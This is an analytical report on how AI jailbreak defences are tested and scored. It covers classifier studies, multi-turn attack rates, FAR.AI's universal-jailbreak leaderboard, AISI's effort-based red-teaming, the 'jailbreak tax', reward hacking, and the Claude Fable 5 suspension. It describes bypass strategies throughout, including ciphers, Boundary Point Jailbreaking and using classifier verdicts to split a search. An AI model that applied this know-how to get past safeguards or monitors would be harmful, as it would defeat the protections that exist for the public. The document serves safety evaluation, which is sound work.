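*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer. The replacement evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. The final version screens every exchange with a low-compute check of the model's internal signals and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

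Cunningham and colleagues compared the versions by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities". These are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
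| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The final version refused 0.05% of production traffic, a much better balance between robustness and refusals than the prototype's.

The ranking of the versions is less certain than it appears in the table, because the counts are small. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the earlier design, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The same calculation for the two-stage version gives 48%, so the data are not enough to distinguish it from the final version. These calculations treat every query as an independent chance of discovery, but one person sends thousands of related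 queries, which makes the evidence even weaker. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

The choice of attackers mattered too. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the programme's figures would have thought the two-stage version safer than it was.

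### Why 95% fewer successes is not 95% less risk

A fall in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% removes 95% of the successes among a fixed set of prompts, but real attackers can try again. If each new attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success after 16 attempts and an 89% chance after 50. For someone willing to make 50 attempts, the classifiers would have cut the chance of getting an answer by only about a tenth.

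Real attempts are not fully independent, which helps the defender, because a classifier that blocks one version of a trick will often block the next. But attackers also learn, and they don't choose their prompts at random. Hundreds of Anthropic's generated prompts still worked with the classifiers on. An attacker who discovers which ones can use only those, so an average that includes the failed prompts is irrelevant to them.

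The attackers whom safeguards fail to stop may also be the most dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people seek help with a weapon and safeguards stop 950. If those 950 were curious or careless and would never have built anything, the risk has hardly changed. But the risk may have fallen by far more than 95% if the other 50 obtain only fragments they can't use.

Sharma and colleagues give an argument for the second possibility. They imagine a project with many sequential steps. Based on the results of their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If an attacker needed a detailed answer every time, the chance of getting ten in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They suggest that safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude, though they present their model as an illustration rather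 than an estimate.

The calculation depends on the steps being independent. They aren't independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the attacker can then expect detailed answers at most of them. The attacker may also retry a failed step or find the information elsewhere. One can't convert the 95% into a particular reduction in risk without knowing who attacks, how often they try and what they need.

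### How the test changes the ranking

A static attack is fixed before the test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. Static attacks are easy to repeat on many models, but defenders can prepare for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with stronger attacks that adapted to those defences.

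Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, has compared the two approaches on 15 commercial models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks over several turns, in which the attacker could respond to refusals.

| Model | Success rate with single prompts | Success rate over several turns |
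|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed at almost the same rate with single prompts, but over several turns GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often. Amazon's three Nova models did better over several turns than with single prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate with single prompts but the lowest of any model over several turns, 7.89%. A buyer could therefore choose Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest model based on the single-prompt results, or Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn results.

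It would be odd for extra turns to make a model safer, since an attacker could always stop after the first. The most likely explanation is that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, so the differences between columns don't isolate the effect of extra turns. The several-turn test also had only about 97 conversations per model, so a gap of two or three percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

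xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88.30% of multi-turn attacks, but switching on its reasoning mode lowered this by 44.83 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. A success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. With single prompts, the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so the overall rates are poor evidence of whether they would help with biological weapons.

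The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much worse a model does under attack. Its "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable responses under normal conditions minus the share under jailbreak attempts. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. In an early version of the benchmark, 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and MLCommons reports that all 39 had lower scores.

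A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. One that gives acceptable responses 50% of the time with or without an attack has no gap, but it is much less safe under attack than one that falls from 99% to 90%, a gap of nine points. Grading errors also distort the gap. MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for its grader. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe responses, respectively, that the grader mislabels, and they are the same with and without an attack, the measured gap is only about 53% of the true one (1 − 0.171 − 0.297 = 0.532). MLCommons says that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

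In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports how a worst-case score changes with the attacker's budget. The attackers use difficult jailbreaks from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and can probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation. At a high budget, the model has to withstand every jailbreak scenario, so one weakness lowers the score sharply even if the model does well on average. This is closer to the situation of a persistent attacker, who needs only one method that works.

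A worst-case score also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such responses, which would make the model appear to have failed. OpenAI expects the results to vary more at high budgets and calls them "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Both ran without the outside classifiers, as they did on the production benchmarks.

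The same system card includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connected apps, so this test no longer distinguishes them. In August 2026 OpenAI added results against GPT-Red, a model it trains to discover new attacks. It reports the average success rate per attempt for these attacks, which isn't comparable to the worst-case jailbreak score.

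The number of attack attempts allowed affects how models compare, even when it is the same for every model. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with results on 17 benchmarks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tracker's prompt injection measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, 94.3%.

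On that measure, Nvidia's model looks about 41 times as vulnerable as the other model. If all 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 17% of the time against Nvidia's model and 0.16% against the other, a ratio of more than 100. With enough attacks, both models' success rates would approach 100% and the ratio would approach one. Calling one model "41 times as vulnerable" as another is therefore meaningless without stating the number of attacks.

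A good result on one of the tracker's benchmarks is also weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. Google had the two best models on prompt injection, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash did very badly on reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task to score well without completing it. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A low success rate within 15 attempts would be weak evidence that those safeguards are adequate, since someone planning a weapon over several months could make thousands of attempts.

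## Universal jailbreaks and the effort needed to find one

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for many requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak works only on a single request or a small topic. Testers who search for universal jailbreaks often report how long the search took or what it cost, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded.

### What counts as universal

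Testers disagree about how many requests a universal jailbreak has to work on and how good the answers have to be. OpenAI set a low bar for the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 before launch. A technique passed the first check if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer hacking tasks. FAR.AI uses a fixed threshold in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemistry or hacking.

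The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires a universal jailbreak to work across a range of malicious requests, but the ones it finds can far exceed that requirement. Its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had identified, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Clymer and colleagues use it for a simple procedure that gives an attacker the equivalent of unrestricted access to the model.

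A jailbreak might get detailed answers to 60 of 72 chemistry requests but never work on the other 12, which all concern one topic. FAR.AI would call it universal because its success rate is 83%, but a tester who required success on every request would not. Clymer and colleagues' definition also depends on whether the answers are correct, because an attacker with unrestricted access would get the model's best answers.

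OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks, and 0% after further fixes.

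OpenAI calls this jailbreak universal because an attacker can use it on many requests without redesigning it. But its 10% success rate is far below FAR.AI's threshold. The jailbreak also gives the attacker only about an eighth of what the model could do without safeguards, so it wouldn't meet Clymer and colleagues' standard either.

The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks also mattered when a US government order led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The order imposed export controls, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company objected that it had seen evidence only of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially involved asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same level of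 capability. Even if both sides agreed on what the technique did, they could disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing the model.

### Why testers measure effort

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so whether a system has one doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Testers can still compare systems by the hours, money and skill needed to find one. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and says it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to discover them.

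AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The finished jailbreaks worked about equally well.

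Each figure describes one successful search, so luck could have affected both. If an expert were equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment and took seven hours on average, they would still find one within the first 10 minutes about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but "40 times" is only a rough ratio.

The choice of systems and subjects matters more, and AISI acknowledges that it can make progress look rapid or very slow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) contrasts the five hours needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer that advertised only the five hours would give a misleading picture of its safeguards in other areas. Even within one category of misuse,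 AISI found systems that answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models don't seem much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

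AISI took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The jailbreak also worked in tasks where the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards. It is also for hacking, while the seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether safeguards had become weaker.

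Hours of expert time also don't account for what the expert already knew. OpenAI's private testers have worked on many of its launches and keep improving their techniques, so they don't start from scratch with each model. A newcomer would have to learn in weeks or months what such a team already knows, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own experts. But a novice who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else needs almost no time.

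### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI names the systems it tested, unlike AISI in its 2025 comparisons. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They assembled the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 using components that tend to work.

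Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were less technical but more openly harmful. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They tried attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 requests, and those that again worked on at least half on all 72. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each request would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so the screening probably discarded few universal jailbreaks.

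| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for someone who searches the same way, not an estimate of what a jailbreak would cost.

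Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model, so a more targeted search might have done better. The costs in the table are for the random search, so a skilled attacker could probably pay less.

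The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as those from the random search. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not reveal new kinds of weakness. Many of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, while those from the random search tended to work in only one.

Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks. Newer models weren't always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

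Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four current models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the real successes when Timm and colleagues compared them with human judgements of 600 responses. The graders also counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

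In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify as universal. The error rate can't be the same for every attack, since ten jailbreaks qualified against Grok 4.3. But some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have worked on most biology requests without being counted as universal.

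Human review makes grading errors a less likely explanation for the good results of the Claude and GPT models. Reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen attacks on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successes after a second review. Timm and colleagues also ran the first stage on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with less reasoning than the other models used. They think more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this choice probably didn't inflate the results of the two strongest models.

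### What the dollar figures include

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is simply the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak:

Cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

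This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests. A candidate that works on at least half of them gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103. If one candidate in ten passes the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. The estimate also rises when the successful candidates are similar, because an attacker is less likely to find one trick that has ten versions than any one of ten unrelated tricks.

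| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is above $14,200 in every domain.

The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the cyber domain, FAR.AI spent $24 per universal jailbreak it found in Grok 4.5, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The estimate for an attacker who stops at the first one is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first test. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any of these amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the estimate, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

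FAR.AI also claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results don't support this if "attack" means a universal jailbreak. The $58 is the average cost of a universal jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither the random attacks nor the expert's attacks produced one for biology.

All these amounts cover only the price of using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of building the toolkit and the wages of the people who run it, so they are hard to compare with AISI's hours. An expert might need very little model usage to find a jailbreak in seven hours, and a jailbreak that costs $58 in model usage could require months of preparation.

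### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, and no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks may reliably elicit dangerous practical help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues think any leading developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

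The standard is meant to show only that a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art protection, not that a model that meets it is secure. This is a sensible way to use a test with a fixed list of attacks, because one reliable jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but even 1,500 failed attacks don't rule out that another would succeed.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its findings before publication so that they could fix the problems. A company could block the listed components and pass the standard more easily without becoming much better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help if the new attacks differ enough from the old.

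### Two different results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on the same model, often within hours. OpenAI reports that these jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. They also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had also withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not AISI's.

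Both results can be right, because the testers used very different methods. FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance. Even the expert selected all 500 without seeing how the models responded, and follow-up messages didn't depend on the model's answers. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run but can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. AISI worked with OpenAI over several rounds, and found new jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to the previous ones.

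AISI also had much more information than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This can greatly shorten a search. For example, an attacker might face two checks and have to guess the one option in 100 that gets past each. Seeing each check's verdict would let the attacker solve them separately in at most 200 attempts, whereas an attacker who learns only whether the whole request succeeded may have to try all 10,000 combinations.

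The effect of skill is harder to isolate. FAR.AI's attacks included 500 by an experienced red-teamer, and none of those was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol either. Expertise alone was not enough when the expert could not adapt. But nobody gave the same expert AISI's access and time, so the results don't show how much skill, access and time each contributed.

The testers also examined the model at different times and on different tasks. FAR.AI tested only chat, with no tools and no long tasks. It tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch, so some of those jailbreaks might have failed on the version FAR.AI tested. But AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones, which is a good reason not to treat the fixes as lasting.

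FAR.AI's result is reasonable evidence that someone using a collection of ready-made attacks will struggle to get broad help from GPT-5.6 Sol, but much weaker evidence about a skilled team that can keep adjusting its approach. AISI's result shows that such a team could break the versions it tested, though a team with ordinary access would probably need more hours than that team did. Neither test measured how long a skilled team would need if it could see only what a customer sees.

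Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI gave them similar inside information and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each took to find. Those figures would help readers judge whether later rounds were harder for attackers than earlier ones.

OpenAI has since reported better results for GPT-6 Astra against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed-attack comparison favours Astra because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. The adaptive test is more convincing because its attackers played no part in Astra's training and differed considerably from those that did. But OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards around the product, and neither measures how many hours an attacker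 would need to break the complete system.

### Whether an attacker needs a universal jailbreak

Critics of the focus on universal jailbreaks argue that a capable group may need help with only one problem. A team of trained biologists stuck on a single step does not need a jailbreak that also works on explosives, or even on most of biology. It can spend all its effort on finding one that works for its own topic. If the team also has people who are good at finding jailbreaks, it can make a new one whenever the old one stops working.

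FAR.AI's method would overlook the jailbreak such a group wants. If a domain consists of six equally large topics, an attack that always works on one and never on the others scores 17%, which is far below the threshold, so it doesn't appear on the leaderboard. A model could have many weaknesses of this kind and still share first place. In practice, even the models that refused the most BioTIER prompts had such a gap on one topic.

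Developers reply that serious harm takes many steps, and an attacker needs help with a lot of them. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of its safeguards. It hypothesizes that attackers would need repeated, tailored help with problems, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about hacking. It says that meaningful help requires dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". Whether the effort grows that fast depends on what happens after a jailbreak attempt fails.

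An attacker might face a task with 50 turns and have a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each. If one failure forces the attacker to restart the whole task, only about 0.5% of runs will succeed (0.9⁵⁰), and the attacker will need almost 200 runs on average. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of turns. But if the attacker can retry only the failed turn, the task takes about 56 attempts at individual turns on average (50 ÷ 0.9), and that number grows only in proportion to the task's length. The attacker's situation is closer to the first case when safeguards ban accounts or make the attacker lose work, and closer to the second when they merely refuse a message.

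Both calculations also treat every turn as a separate obstacle. If an attacker's 50 turns all concern the same subject, a jailbreak too narrow to count as universal can still work on all of them, which makes it as useful to that attacker as a universal one.

The developers' argument is therefore strongest for novices, who need help with many different things, may not notice a wrong answer, and are less able to invent a new jailbreak for each step. If universal jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find, that is useful evidence that safeguards will hinder novices. An expert group with one gap in its knowledge needs only a jailbreak for that gap, which may take far less effort to find. Neither AISI's headline times nor FAR.AI's leaderboard measures that effort.

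## What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still leave the attacker no better off. The model may give a wrong answer, or one that the attacker could have found with a search engine. Attack success rates often count both kinds of answer as successes.

Suppose testers record 100 successful attacks. In 60 of them the answer is correct and detailed enough to use, and in ten of those 60 the attacker could not have got it from any other tool. All 100 attacks show that the safeguards failed, but only ten made the attacker more capable. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a similar point after FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro. WIRED quotes him as saying that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His objection to relying on the count is fair, but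 it doesn't show that these jailbreaks were mild.

### Wrong answers after a successful bypass

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and nobody should test them by building one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They took maths problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, made language models refuse those subjects, and then applied eight published jailbreaks. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

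Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy when jailbroken covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems before researchers trained it to refuse them. Under the most damaging jailbreak, its accuracy then fell by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy, so the refusal training had not destroyed its ability. The researchers also reworded maths problems to sound harmful, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training would make it refuse most of them. Two jailbreaks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

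Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak works and its "jailbreak tax", the share of the model's accuracy that is lost. In an invented example, one jailbreak gets answers to 99% of questions with a tax of 90%, and another gets answers to only 20% with no tax. If the original model would answer everything correctly, the first yields about 10 correct answers per 100 questions and the second yields 20. Ranking them by attack success rate would put the less useful jailbreak first.

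Wrong answers also set some attackers back more than others. A hacker can run code and quickly find out whether it works, but a novice following a laboratory procedure may lose weeks before noticing a mistake, if they notice it at all.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found similarly high taxes in small and large Llama models, and concluded that greater capability doesn't reduce the tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for Claude. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers, to five sets of harmless science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

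| Questions | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

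Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. On the other four sets it lost only about 3.5% on average.

The multiple-choice format makes the losses look smaller than they are, because a model would score 25% on the four-option weapons-related biology questions by guessing. Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its total score on these questions, but 47% of the part of its score above that 25%. Measured this way, the loss for Opus 4.6 rises only from about 2% to 3%.

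The two teams may disagree about capability because they used different attacks. Most of the jailbreaks in the Claude study were ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. The most damaging jailbreaks in the earlier study had a second model rewrite the request, so better decoding would not have helped. Neither team tested more than a few models, and it is unclear which pattern holds for models from other companies.

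An attacker also cares more about how good the answers are than about how much the jailbreak degraded them. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. A strong model can therefore be more useful to an attacker after a jailbreak than a weaker model with no safeguards.

The average of 7.7% includes many jailbreaks that current classifiers would stop. The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. Getting past the classifier doesn't prove that the model gave harmful help. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on harmless questions and assume that the small loss carries over to harmful ones.

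Jailbreaks reduced the model's performance more on long tasks than on the question sets. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 acted as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score across nine jailbreaks, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost 8 to 15% on the question sets.

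This is weak evidence that long tasks protect a model. Zhu and colleagues adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. For example, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol barely lowered the model's score on hacking tasks. But the ciphers in the Claude test disguised only part of the agent's work, so a monitor would probably have caught an attacker who used them.

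Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. A developer that wants to claim a loss of capability should test for it with the particular model, jailbreak and task. A year earlier, Anthropic had counted this loss as an extra source of protection in its own safety argument.

### Evidence from people using jailbreaks

That argument appears in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which includes scores from the public jailbreaking challenge of February 2025. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed averaged about 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for the helpful-only model.

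Much of this gap may come from the pass mark rather than the jailbreaks. The pass mark averaged 4.4 points, and participants moved on as soon as they reached it, which Anthropic acknowledges is probably a large part of the explanation. On one question, the jailbroken answers even scored higher than the helpful-only model's, 4.8 against 4.4. The challenge provides better evidence that a jailbreak needs reworking for each new question, because participants who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of active effort to answer the eighth.

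An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model. Anthropic ran a preliminary trial with a recently discovered jailbreak, and regards the result as further evidence that even a successful jailbreak can make a model significantly less capable. The trial examined only one jailbreak strategy, so the result may not hold for others. Anthropic says more research is needed on how jailbreaks affect the help attackers get.

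In another Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without safeguards. Comparing their plans measures how much the model helps when it has no safeguards. A third group with a jailbroken version of the safeguarded model would show how much of that help an attacker would still get.

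Suppose the average scores in such a trial were 40 with the internet alone, 60 with the jailbroken model and 80 with the unmitigated model. The jailbreak would have lowered the score by 25% but the uplift by 50%, from 40 points to 20. If the internet group had scored 60, the same jailbreak would have given no uplift. How much the lost accuracy matters therefore depends on what attackers can do without the model.

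### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over what a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had given its users. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June but gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials on 11 June. It also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon engineers gave their findings to the Commerce Department on 12 June.

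That day the government imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Amazon had reported. Many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. All eight models tested on the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the hacking ability unique to Mythos 5. Fable 5 had blocked the work only because of its wide safety margin.

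Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic's view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than the severity of this bypass.

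On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added its new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

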